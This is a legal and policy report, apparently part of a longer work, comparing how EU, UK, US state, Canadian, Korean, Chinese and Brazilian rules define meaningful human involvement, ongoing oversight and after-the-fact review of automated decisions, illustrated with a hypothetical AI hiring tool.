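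The guidance does not appear to be final. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and on 13 November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The statutory definition has been in force since February, so British organisations have to apply the law with only draft guidance.

Most employers in the ICO's recruitment study thought that their tools only supported decisions, and the study suggests that many of them were wrong. The ICO's draft impact assessment for the guidance (ICO, 2026) also refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

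The mistake can be hard for outsiders to discover. According to Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*, the ICO expects employers that automate recruitment to test for bias, including through monthly reviews, to tell jobseekers how they use automation, and to explain the right to challenge a decision. An employer that wrongly believes its recruiters make the decisions will not tell rejected candidates about that right, so they are unlikely to complain and the employer has no reason to reconsider.

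### California's definition

California's privacy regulator finalised its rules on automated decision-making technology in July 2025. They cover technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace or substantially replace human decision-making. A person's involvement takes a tool outside the rules only if that person understands the tool's output, analyses it and has authority over the decision, which are the three conditions from the opening hiring example.

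An earlier draft also covered technology that substantially facilitated a human decision, for instance by providing a score that served as a key factor. It would have applied to the kind of case Huq describes, in which a person decides but AI materially influences the result. The regulator dropped that part before adopting the rules. The adopted rules don't apply to a business if its reviewer meets the three conditions, however much weight the reviewer gives the score.

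The rules apply only to significant decisions, which include those about hiring, pay, lending, housing, education and healthcare. A business that uses the technology for such a decision must notify people beforehand, explain the decision on request, and in many cases let them opt out.

### The tests side by side

| Element | EU: Article 22 and the guidelines | UK: Articles 22A to 22D and the ICO's draft | California |
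|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | In the taking of the decision | Before the organisation applies the decision, while a person can still change it | In the making of the decision |
| Power | Authority to change the decision | Ability, discretion and authority to change it | Authority to make or change it |
| Knowledge | Competence to change the decision | Understanding of the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | Knowing how to interpret and use the output |
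| Information | All the relevant data | The data and factors behind the decision | The output and any other relevant information |
| Which cases | Each decision, by implication | Each decision; spot checks are not enough | Each decision, by implication |
| Reliance on a score | The score is itself a decision if someone "draws strongly" on it | The extent of profiling counts | No separate rule |
| Records | The impact assessment should describe the involvement | The organisation should record how the person was involved | Not part of the definition |
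| Status | In force; amendment under negotiation | Statute in force; guidance in draft | Businesses must comply by 1 January 2027 |

The British and Californian tests are each stricter in some respects. A recruiter who knows what the tool's colours mean but not how it calculates them could qualify in California and fall short of the ICO's training criterion. The ICO accepts it when the HR manager issues a warning after looking only at clocking-in data, but in California the manager might also have to consider other relevant information, such as an email explaining that the employee's train had been cancelled.

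None of the tests requires the reviewer to disagree with the system at a certain rate. That is sensible, because reviewers should often agree with a good tool. But they may also agree because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. An approval rate of 99 per cent could have either cause. To tell which, a regulator would need to know what the reviewer looked at, for how long, and what happened in the cases where the output was wrong.

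### Fifty out of two thousand

Suppose 2,000 people apply for a job through the invented Canadian tool. The tool ranks them by predicted performance and shows the recruiter the top 50. The recruiter, who has full authority to depart from the ranking, reads these 50 applications carefully and picks eight people to interview. The 1,950 applicants outside the top 50 receive a rejection email.

The laws protect individuals, and each of the 2,000 applicants received an outcome. For an applicant ranked 51st, the decision that mattered was to leave them out of the top 50, and no person considered it. The employer might say instead that it made a single decision, choosing eight people from a pool, and that a recruiter made it with the tool's help. Most of the employers in the ICO's study thought of their tools this way. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), another part of the draft guidance, warns that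 an organisation can easily misjudge whether a person was involved at the right point if it misidentifies the actual decision.

The 42 people whom the recruiter read about and turned down received a human decision if the recruiter meets the other criteria. Rejecting the other 1,950 is a solely automated decision under the ICO's draft, and almost certainly under Article 22 too, given the GDPR's e-recruiting example. California's rules also apply to those rejections, because the employer used the tool's output to make them without human involvement.

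The employer's possible defences do not change this. The recruiter could have scrolled down to number 51, but being able to review an application is different from reviewing it. Checking 100 random applications from the bottom of the list would be a good way to look for errors, but it would still leave 1,850 that nobody had read.

The employer's best argument may be that a person chose the number 50, but the tool can't apply that cut-off without ranking the applicants, which involves evaluating each of them. In the ICO's draft, a system that simply applies a rule set by a human is not necessarily making a decision of its own. The ICO gives the example of a business that decides which payment cards to accept. An employer could plausibly make the same argument if the job required a driving licence and the tool rejected everyone who had said they did not have one. By contrast, the ICO does count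 it as a decision when a lettings platform analyses people's rental history and behaviour to decide whether they may rent.

Removing the cut-off would not necessarily help. The recruiter might start at the top of the list and stop at number 50, after finding eight good candidates. The recruiter would have chosen where to stop, but the tool would still have determined who came after that point. The ICO's draft includes a hospital whose system sorts incoming patients by urgency. Triage on that basis is automated decision-making if no one is meaningfully involved, so ranking people can itself be a significant decision.

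It also matters who runs the tool. If the Canadian company processes applications on the employer's instructions, the employer is responsible for the automated rejections. If the company instead scored candidates on its own account and sold the rankings to many employers, its position would resemble SCHUFA's. An employer that never looked below number 50 would be drawing on the ranking about as strongly as it could, so the company might be making its own automated decision under EU law.

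Once the employer accepts that the 1,950 rejections are automated, its duties depend on which law applies. In the UK, it can keep the arrangement if it provides the four safeguards and meets the extra conditions for any special category data. In California, it has to give notice before using the tool and explain the result on request. It might not have to offer an opt-out, because the state exempts hiring tools that assess only a person's ability to do the job, as long as they work for that purpose and do not discriminate unlawfully.

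In the EU the employer also needs one of the exceptions in Article 22. The Working Party's guidelines describe a similar case, in which a popular employer receives tens of thousands of applications and cannot practically identify suitable candidates without automated sifting. Under the guidelines, automation may then be necessary with a view to entering into a contract. An employer with two thousand applications has a weaker case. One recruiter spending five minutes on each could read them all in about four weeks, which is expensive but possible, so a regulator could reasonably refuse the exception. Under the Commission's proposed amendment, the fact that a person could read them would no longer count against the employer.

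## What effective oversight requires while a system runs

The employer with 2,000 applicants could avoid the rules on automated decisions by paying recruiters to read every file properly. In the EU, someone would still have to oversee the hiring tool, because Article 14 of the AI Act applies to the tool based on its purpose, regardless of who makes the decisions. That duty lasts as long as the employer uses the tool.

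The two requirements also have different consequences when they aren't met. A decision made without meaningful human involvement can still be lawful, but extra rules apply to it. If nobody can effectively oversee a high-risk system, someone has broken the AI Act, even if all the system's outputs so far have been right. For hiring tools, this applies from December 2027, when the high-risk duties start.

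Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor a system and able to intervene to substantially reduce the risks it creates. An overseer who watches the hiring tool for a month without intervening may have done the job well, as long as they would have noticed and stopped a faulty output.

### The five abilities in Article 14

Most of Article 14 concerns the provider. The consolidated text of July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. It is especially meant for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy.

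The provider can build oversight measures into the system, such as an override button, or identify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as a monthly comparison of scores by age group. It can also do both. The measures have to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

Article 14(4) lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do:

- **(a) Understand and monitor the system.** They need to know its relevant capacities and limitations and be able to detect anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. The provider of the hiring tool might have to explain that it scores very short answers unreliably, and supply a display that shows a sudden drop in scores.
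- **(b) Remain aware of automation bias.** This matters most for systems that recommend decisions to people, as the hiring tool does.
- **(c) Interpret the output correctly.** A recruiter should know whether a score of 70 means a 70 per cent chance of doing well in the job or a better result than 70 per cent of applicants.
- **(d) Decide against the system in any particular situation.** They must be able to leave it unused, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.
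- **(e) Intervene or stop it.** A stop button or similar procedure must bring the system to a halt in a safe state. For the hiring tool, that presumably means that no more rejections go out and no applications disappear.

The provider has to enable people to do these things "as appropriate and proportionate", so not every system needs every measure. Article 14(4) also doesn't require the overseers to do them. If a provider supplied a good override button and an employer's recruiters never used it, the fault would probably lie with the employer.

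*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) criticises the list for mixing very concrete items, such as the stop button, with vague ones, such as understanding a system's limitations. It also calls it odd that the list includes automation bias but no other psychological problem, such as exhaustion or hindsight bias. A more practical gap is that the list never mentions the system's input. Suppose the hiring tool transcribes spoken answers and garbles one. A recruiter who understands the score perfectly but can't see the transcript has no reason to doubt the score. A court might decide that point (a) includes access to the input, because a garbled transcript is an anomaly, but the text does not settle this.

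Recital 73, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, adds that oversight measures should, where appropriate, guarantee that a system has built-in operational constraints it cannot override and that it responds to its human operator. Recitals help courts interpret the articles but do not create duties on their own.

Providers must choose the oversight measures before they know much about the workplace. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi argue in *Better together?* (2025) that this could leave discrimination undetected, because a general design cannot anticipate every context and the Act does not require providers and deployers to cooperate on oversight before the system is used. The Canadian company may have designed its monthly comparison for office jobs, while an employer uses the tool to hire night-shift warehouse workers, many of whom answer in their second language. The provider must monitor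 its product after sale, which could reveal the problem, but only after the tool has scored some of those workers.

### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, such as by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. If a stadium's cameras match a visitor to a list of banned supporters, the stewards may not turn the visitor away because of the match until two such people have confirmed it.

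Article 14 of the EU AI Act generally bars deployers from acting on a match from a remote biometric identification system until at least two people have separately confirmed it. By Baum and Laux's own test, these two people are a gate. The rest of the article fits their view of oversight as a switch, since it calls for overseers who can override the system's output or stop the system.

The word "separately" matters because it affects how many errors a second check catches. *TechDispatch #2/2025*, a September 2025 report from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions use personal data, describes two ways to organise that check. One person can review the other's decision, or both can assess the case without knowing what the other concluded. If each person wrongly confirms one false match in ten and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only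 one false match in a hundred. If the second person always follows the first, the error rate stays at one in ten. Real results would probably fall somewhere in between, since the same blurred image can mislead both people.

The two-person rule has a large exception for systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, where it does not apply if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A stadium might therefore need two people to turn a visitor away, while police in the same city need fewer to act on a match. When police use a system that identifies people from recordings, Article 26 still forbids decisions with adverse legal effects based solely on its output. This restriction is a version of the involvement threshold and is weaker than a double check.

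### What the deployer must do

*Article 26*, as presented on the European Commission's website, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also use the system according to its instructions and monitor how it operates. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay.

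The deployer must keep the automatically generated logs that it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose, normally at least six months. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. If the system makes or helps make decisions about people, as the hiring tool does, the deployer must generally tell those people too. Banks and other financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in EU financial law, so a foreign supervisor may need to look under those rules for evidence of how a bank monitors its credit-scoring system.

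Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise oversight as they choose. An employer could make each recruiter responsible for overseeing the scores of their own candidates, but the recruiter's duties would then conflict. Sterz and colleagues describe an HR manager who has to invite only the best candidates and also correct unfairness in the tool. If the only way to correct it is to invite people whom the tool rates as less suitable, the manager cannot fully do both. Baum and Laux recommend giving a second, independent person the task of looking at the system as a whole.

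Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three layers, which would suit this employer. A recruiter who corrects one candidate's score is doing real-time oversight. Systemic oversight means looking for patterns across many cases, such as low scores for people with employment gaps. In the third layer, a compliance officer would check that the employer was meeting its legal and contractual obligations, and could order changes if it wasn't. The AI Act does not require this arrangement. Corrêa and colleagues object that Article 14 deals mainly with technical measures and does not explicitly mention organisational ones, which may put too much of the burden on the individual overseer.

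### Standards for human oversight

Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows one is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. No such standard exists yet for human oversight. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists it among the subjects still being worked on.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025), the two bodies responsible, decided to speed up the process. If a draft gets a positive result in the Enquiry consultation, they will publish it without the usual formal vote and address the comments in the next version. They call this an exceptional and temporary measure. The law firm CMS reports that the two bodies also planned to have a smaller group finish the most delayed drafts, and that several members of the technical committee warned that the changes could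 undermine consensus. The first oversight standard may therefore be published with known objections unanswered, and a foreign government that copied it into its own rules would have to watch for the second version.

Even a finished standard would not settle what "effective" means. Sterz and colleagues point out that it would create only a presumption of conformity, so in a dispute a court would still have to decide whether people could effectively oversee the system. They also doubt that Article 14(4) gives the standards bodies enough guidance to write a standard that would survive a legal challenge. Corrêa and colleagues mention ISO/IEC 42105, an international project that will give organisations of all kinds guidance on human oversight across an AI system's life. It could help countries use the same vocabulary, but it would not by itself create a presumption of conformity under the AI Act.

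### South Korea and the Council of Europe

Like Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, South Korea's duty to have people supervise high-impact AI concerns the system and continues while the system runs, but it is much less specific. English summaries of the Korean law include no list of abilities like the one in Article 14(4), no requirement that a second person verify biometric matches, and no requirement that supervisors have enough support. The ministry's guidelines can fill in some of this. Without them, a Korean business could reasonably ask whether one engineer with access to an off switch is enough, or whether it needs someone who understands hiring. The Korean duty may also not cover the employers whose decisions determine whether oversight works. An employer that only screens its own applicants probably owes no duties under the Korean law, yet it decides how long its recruiters have for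 each file. Article 26 of the EU's Act gives the employer duties of its own.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with many members outside the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Article 8 obliges states that join to have "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" suited to the context and risks. It does not require a human to oversee each system. The convention's explanatory report includes audits, certification schemes and supervisory authorities among its examples of oversight, so a state might argue that it complies by having a regulator inspect hiring tools once a year, even if nobody monitors them between inspections.

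The convention binds states but gives them some choice in how they deal with private companies that are not acting for public authorities. This makes it easier for countries with different legal systems to join, but it also means that two countries can both truthfully report that they meet Article 8 when only one of them requires that someone be able to stop a system.

### What makes an overseer effective

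Sterz and colleagues, a group of computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and psychologists, begin with the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. They then ask what a person needs in order to do that, and arrive at four conditions:

- **Causal power:** the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it.
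- **Self-control:** the person can decide on a course of action and follow it through. Someone who is exhausted, or whose job is so dull that their mind inevitably wanders, may lack this.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to reduce the risks, while giving suitable weight to other interests.

On this account, a person is an effective overseer if and only if all four conditions hold. How much power or knowledge the overseer needs depends on the context. Someone overseeing a factory robot may need a stop button within reach, while someone overseeing a tool that recommends university applicants may only need to be able to disregard a recommendation and report the problem.

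According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions also make someone morally responsible. If a recruiter could not have known that a score was wrong, blaming them for accepting it would be unfair and would distract from whoever designed the job that way. The EDPS report likewise warns against using overseers as scapegoats.

Philosophers have also looked for human control in the system as a whole, including its designers and the organisation around it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) developed such an account during the debate over autonomous weapons, in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, and proposed two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

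A system satisfies **tracking** if it responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. Its behaviour would change if those reasons or facts changed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a failure of tracking in an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow. It gave good results until someone showed it a husky in the snow. A hiring tool could fail in the same way if it learned that successful employees rarely had gaps in their CVs. It might do well for years and still reject an excellent candidate who had taken time off to care for a parent.

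**Tracing** requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. The same person must understand both the system and their own responsibility. Suppose the Canadian engineers know that the tool handles short answers badly but assume that employers are responsible for its use. The head of recruitment accepts that responsibility but believes the sales brochure's claims about the tool. Nobody meets the condition, even though each company can name someone who appears responsible.

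*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that meaningful human control depends less on a direct causal link than on how closely a system's behaviour follows its controllers' reasons and goals. A system may follow them closely without anyone at the controls. A recruiter with an override button has causal power over a hiring tool even if the tool tracks the wrong property.

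Tracking has a serious limitation as a legal test, because someone has to decide whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control while pursuing bad goals. A tool that carried out an employer's wish to avoid older workers could satisfy tracking if the employer's reasons were the relevant ones, but it would fail if the relevant reasons were those behind discrimination law. A legislator could choose the second reading, but that would be a political choice.

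### From philosophy to working hours

The EDPS report adopts Sterz and colleagues' four conditions but replaces self-control with agency, meaning that the operator must be able to override the system when appropriate. Self-control is mainly about the operator's state, while agency, as the EDPS uses it, also depends on the employer. According to the report, operators can exercise agency only if they do not fear consequences for overriding the system. It recommends enough time for review, decent working conditions, and training that includes examples of the system failing.

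The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, from May 2026, turns this advice into specific items for EU institutions to check. Operators should have a maximum workload for each shift and no other tasks while overseeing the system. They should have "cool-down" periods after emotionally demanding or high-stakes decisions, and be able to halt the whole system without risk of reprisal if they suspect a systemic problem. The organisation should record and analyse all overrides, and more than one person should independently check decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights.

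These items are easier to audit than the philosophical conditions. An inspector can count the cases an operator handles in a shift, but would have trouble measuring epistemic access. Neither EDPS document is law. The report is not meant to interpret the legislation, and the checklist is meant for self-assessment, not for testing compliance. The checklist warns that a system which needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm is not ready for use.

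Volker Türk's list at the United Nations session is the shortest of these standards and the only one to make independence a separate requirement. It also includes authority, competence, time and the power to alter or stop a system. Türk also asked for an identified person, which helps with tracing, but naming someone does not guarantee that they understand the system. Türk did not mention the overseer's intentions. Independence would remove pressure from the employer, which is a common reason for bad intentions, but it would not correct an overseer's own prejudice.

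The table compares the criteria with the laws and the two non-binding lists. "Open" means the wording neither names the criterion nor rules it out.

| Criterion | EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | South Korea's AI Basic Act | Council of Europe convention, Article 8 | EDPS report and checklist | Türk's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Yes: override, stop, authority | Yes, in general terms | Open | Yes | Yes |
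| Epistemic access | Yes: limitations, outputs, training; input not named | Open | Open | Yes | Competence |
| Self-control | Partly: awareness of automation bias | Open | Open | Yes: workload limits, rotation, breaks | Partly, through time |
| Fitting intentions | Not directly | Open | Open | Yes | No |
| Time | Not named; perhaps part of "support" | Open | Open | Yes | Yes |
| Independence | Not named; perhaps part of "authority" | Open | Open | Partly: no reprisals, independent second check | Yes |
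| Tracking | Partly, through design duties such as accuracy | Partly, through risk management | Open | Partly: fairness and system design | No |
| Tracing | Partly: assigned overseers, but no one person needs the full picture | Partly, through documentation | Open | Partly: documented roles | Partly: an identified person |

The AI Act covers power and knowledge well. It is weakest in the rows that depend on how an employer treats its staff, and the next two cases come from those rows.

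### Twenty seconds a case

An employer gives a well-trained recruiter full authority to override its hiring tool, but only 20 seconds to review each application. At that pace, the recruiter gets through 1,440 applications in an eight-hour day.

The recruiter has causal power, since the override button works, but lacks epistemic access, because nobody can read a CV and a set of interview answers in 20 seconds. That might be enough time if the recruiter only had to check that the tool had attached each score to the right person. Similarly, the EDPS report notes that it takes less time to confirm that a photograph shows someone driving than to judge whether it shows a driving offence.

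The arrangement fails Türk's list because the recruiter does not have time. It also fails the EDPS checklist, which includes realistic timeframes. The outcome under the AI Act is less certain. The provider may have built in all five abilities from Article 14(4), and the employer has supplied competence, training and authority, so a regulator would have to argue that "necessary support" includes enough time. That is a sensible reading, since support should enable someone to do the job, but no court has confirmed it. The provider could remove the doubt by stating a minimum review time in the instructions for use, which the employer must follow. In South Korea, a trained person with an override button might be enough to satisfy the duty.

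Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that responsibility can trace back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver, for example, is responsible because he decided to drink before driving. Here, responsibility would trace back to the manager who set the pace, if the manager understood how that pace would affect the reviews.

The employer could also use the recruiter's time differently. In four workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Participants often tried to check everything, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches such as focusing on borderline cases or on the system's known weaknesses. The workshops explored how people experienced the task and what they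 wanted from an interface, so they do not show which approach catches the most errors.

If the recruiter followed that advice and spent five minutes on each of the 96 most doubtful applications, the employer would probably have better oversight of the tool. But the other 1,344 applications each day would have no human involvement, and the UK's rules on automated decisions would clearly apply to any of them the tool rejected. The employer would lose little, because a 20-second glance is unlikely to count as meaningful involvement anyway. Still, an employer that mainly wants to stay outside those rules has a reason to keep the recruiter clicking through all 1,440.

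### A penalty for overrides

Another employer gives its recruiter half an hour for each application but cuts their bonus whenever they override the tool. The recruiter reads everything and notices that the tool has misjudged someone, but leaves the score as it is.

Sterz and colleagues distinguish options that only seem to exist, such as a broken stop button, from real but unattractive ones. The override works, so on their account the recruiter still has causal power, and clearly has knowledge as well. But the recruiter lacks fitting intentions, because the bonus gives them an interest in agreeing with the tool. Under the EDPS's version of the conditions, the recruiter also lacks agency, because they have good reason to fear the consequences of overriding the tool.

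Public agencies have created similar pressures. The EDPS report describes an algorithm that Poland's employment offices used between 2014 and 2019 to sort jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers had the authority to change a person's category, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, used an automated system to compare welfare recipients' income records and generate debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but their targets rewarded volume over accuracy, and many processed notices without proper review.

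Paperwork can also act as a penalty. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people may avoid overriding a system if they have to file a report each time and doubt that they can justify their decision. The EDPS checklist could add to this problem because it asks organisations to record and analyse every override. These records are useful, but if only overrides require an explanation, it is easier to agree with the system. An organisation could reduce the problem by asking for a short reason whether people agree with the system or override it.

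Employers have legitimate reasons to examine overrides. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist overseer who deliberately reverses high rankings for people of colour, and an employer that ignored this would be failing its applicants. But the consequences for a recruiter should depend on whether the override was wrong, because a deduction for every override punishes recruiters for correcting the tool as much as for abusing their power to override it.

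Article 26 does not mention such penalties. A regulator could argue that a recruiter who is penalised for using their authority does not really have it, but this reading is also untested. Even the EDPS checklist protects staff from reprisal only for halting the whole system. An EU institution could tick that item while penalising staff for changing individual decisions, although this would contradict the advice in the earlier report.

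A regulator could not tell what is wrong in either case from the number of overrides alone. Timestamps in the system's logs might show how fast the recruiter with 20 seconds works, but the regulator would have to ask for the other employer's pay policy to find the deduction.

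## Human review after the decision

A rejected job applicant gets an email, but she cannot find out how long the recruiters spend on each file or what happens to their bonuses. If the hiring tool was wrong about her, her best hope is human review, in which someone looks at the decision again. A reviewer has help that an overseer, who must notice faults unaided, does not, because the reviewer hears from the person who knows the case best.

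Laws differ on who may request a review, who conducts it, what the reviewer must see, and whether the decision stands in the meantime.

### The European safeguards

Under Article 22(3) of the GDPR, the controller (the organisation responsible for the data) must provide the human intervention, so an employer reviews its own rejections. If the decision is based on a national law rather than on a contract or consent, that law must contain its own safeguards, which can vary between countries. According to the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines, the reviewer should meet much the same standards as someone involved before the decision, but should also consider any new information from the person affected by it.

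The UK's Article 22C gives similar rights over every significant decision that is solely automated, whatever its legal basis. The ICO's draft guidance *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) warns organisations not to confuse human intervention after a decision with human involvement in making it. The reviewer should have access to the data and original facts that the system used, and must be able to change the result. Spot checks don't satisfy this safeguard because the affected person does not initiate them. The organisation has to act on a request within one month, or within three if the case is complex or the person has made several requests.

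Neither law suspends the decision. Under Article 18 of the GDPR, someone who disputes the accuracy of their data can make an organisation restrict its use of that data while it checks, but this does not undo a rejection or keep a job open.

### Colorado

Colorado passed an AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the law. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave 1 January as the start date.

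The Colorado right is broader than the European ones because it also covers decisions that people make with a machine's help. Someone can ask for review if an automated output, such as a ranking or score, "materially influenced" a decision that went against them. The output must have been more than a trivial factor and must have affected the outcome.

This could matter to the 42 applicants in the earlier example whom the tool put in its top 50 but the recruiter rejected. If the recruiter was meaningfully involved, they have no right to review in the UK, but they might in Colorado. According to a US Chamber of Commerce submission, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the state's October draft rules presume material influence if the decision-maker looked at an output about the person and the outcome was consistent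 with it. But the tool had in effect recommended these 42, so the presumption may not help them. They would then have to show that a low place within the top 50 counted against them.

Crenshaw objects that the presumption also applies when a trained reviewer independently reaches the same conclusion as the tool. That is true, but the employer can rebut the presumption with evidence of independent review, which only the employer is likely to have.

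The statute defines the review more fully than the GDPR does. The reviewer must be trained for the task and have authority to override the decision. They must consider the available relevant primary evidence and not "default to the system output". They also need enough information to understand the output's intended use, its limitations and the main factors behind it. However, the employer has to offer review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

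The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, would determine whether human review is reasonable based on the size of the harm, whether the outcome is reversible, the cost of the review, the deployer's size and the supply of qualified reviewers. The deployer would have to prove that a review is unreasonable. The draft presumes that review is reasonable when someone faces a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need, such as housing. Whenever feasible, the reviewer must be someone who neither made the original decision nor works under the person who did, and no automated decision tool may assist.

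Even under this draft, a reviewer can sometimes confirm a decision without looking at the underlying evidence. In one example, a shop's system refuses a customer a store credit card. The reviewer checks only that the system worked as intended and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold, then confirms the refusal. In another, a landlord's system counts rental violations that the tenant had been cleared of, and the reviewer has to consider the tenant's evidence. The evidence a reviewer must consider therefore depends on what the person says went wrong.

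The August draft is also the only one of these texts that expressly requires the deployer, where possible, to suspend an adverse outcome while it corrects wrong data. The statute contains no such rule. The department revised the draft in October, and the attorney general must adopt final rules by 1 January. Crenshaw considers the October provisions on human review still more prescriptive than the statute, while the privacy group EPIC and two other organisations asked for stronger rules.

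### Canada's impact levels and Quebec's right to be heard

Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to government departments, not private employers. Before using a system, a department answers a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system on one of four levels:

- **Level I:** little or no impact, reversible and brief.
- **Level II:** moderate impact, likely to be reversible and short-term.
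- **Level III:** high impact, difficult to reverse and ongoing.
- **Level IV:** very high impact, irreversible and perpetual.

A system may decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV. At every level, the department must tell people about any recourse they have to challenge the decision. The directive creates no new appeal, so the answers to the four questions depend on the programme. A benefits claimant may have a tribunal, while someone else may have only an internal complaint or judicial review.

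The boundary between levels II and III determines whether a person makes the final decision or only hears challenges to it. Level II extends to 50 per cent of the maximum score. If a department has taken at least 80 per cent of the available mitigation measures, the assessment reduces the system's impact score by 15 per cent. A system that scores 55 per cent could therefore drop from level III to level II, which would let the department automate the final decision. Mitigation is a reason to lower the score, but a measure such as good documentation doesn't make a wrong decision easier to reverse.

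Since September 2023, Quebec's Law 25 has required private companies to tell people when a decision about them is based exclusively on automated processing, at the latest when announcing the decision. On request, the company must disclose the personal information it used and the reasons and main factors behind the decision. It must also let the person submit observations to a member of staff "in a position to review the decision". Unlike the GDPR, the law applies even if the decision is not significant. But the right to be heard is clearer than any right to have the decision reconsidered, because the law does not specify what the member of staff must examine or require them to give a reasoned answer.

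### A right to refuse, and a review without a person

Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, gives people the right to demand an explanation of automated decisions that have a significant influence on their rights and interests, and to refuse decisions made solely by automated means. An organisation that still wants to decide presumably has to involve a person, but the article does not specify who that should be, what they should look at, or what happens to a decision that has already taken effect.

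South Korea's data protection law has included a similar right since March 2024. If someone refuses a fully automated decision that significantly affects them, the organisation must stop applying the decision or take another measure, such as having a person process the case again, unless it has a justifiable reason not to. People cannot refuse decisions based on consent, a contract or a specific law, but they can still ask for an explanation.

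Brazil's data protection law originally gave people a right to review "by a natural person". A provisional measure removed those words in December 2018. Congress tried to restore a version of the requirement in 2019, but the president vetoed it, arguing that it would make many start-ups' business plans unworkable and affect credit-risk analysis. Article 20 now gives people a right to request review of solely automated decisions that affect their interests, but does not require a person to do the review. A company can therefore answer the request with another automated decision. That may work when the data were wrong, since the same tool may reach a different result with the right data, but a faulty tool will probably repeat its mistake. A table of national laws would therefore be wrong to list Brazil under "human review" on the basis of Article 20.

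| Law | Who may ask | Who reviews | What the reviewer must see | Is the decision suspended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 22(3) | People subject to significant, solely automated decisions based on contract or consent | A person acting for the organisation | All relevant data and the person's additions, under the guidelines | No |
| UK: Article 22C | People subject to any significant, solely automated decision | A trained person acting for the organisation | The system's data and the person's evidence, under the draft guidance | No |
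| Colorado: SB 26-189 | People with an adverse outcome that an output materially influenced | A trained person with authority to override | Relevant, available primary evidence | Not in the statute; while data are corrected, in the August draft |
| Canada: federal directive | People with recourse under the programme | Depends on the recourse | Depends on the recourse | Depends on the recourse |
| Quebec: Law 25 | People subject to any exclusively automated decision | Staff in a position to review | The person's observations | No |
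| China: Article 24 | People significantly affected, who may refuse a solely automated decision | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| South Korea: data protection law | People significantly affected by a fully automated decision | A person, if the organisation chooses reprocessing | Not specified | Sometimes: the organisation may have to stop applying it |
| Brazil: Article 20 | People whose interests a solely automated decision affects | A person or a machine | Not specified | No |

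### Why review needs an explanation

An applicant who does not know why the tool rejected her can only reply that she disagrees. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union established how much an organisation has to tell her.

The case began when a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency, had automatically assessed her as a poor risk. An Austrian court held in 2019 that the agency owed her a better explanation, but she could not get the ruling enforced. The information the agency had given her even suggested that her credit was good. A court in Vienna then appointed an expert, who thought she should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value.

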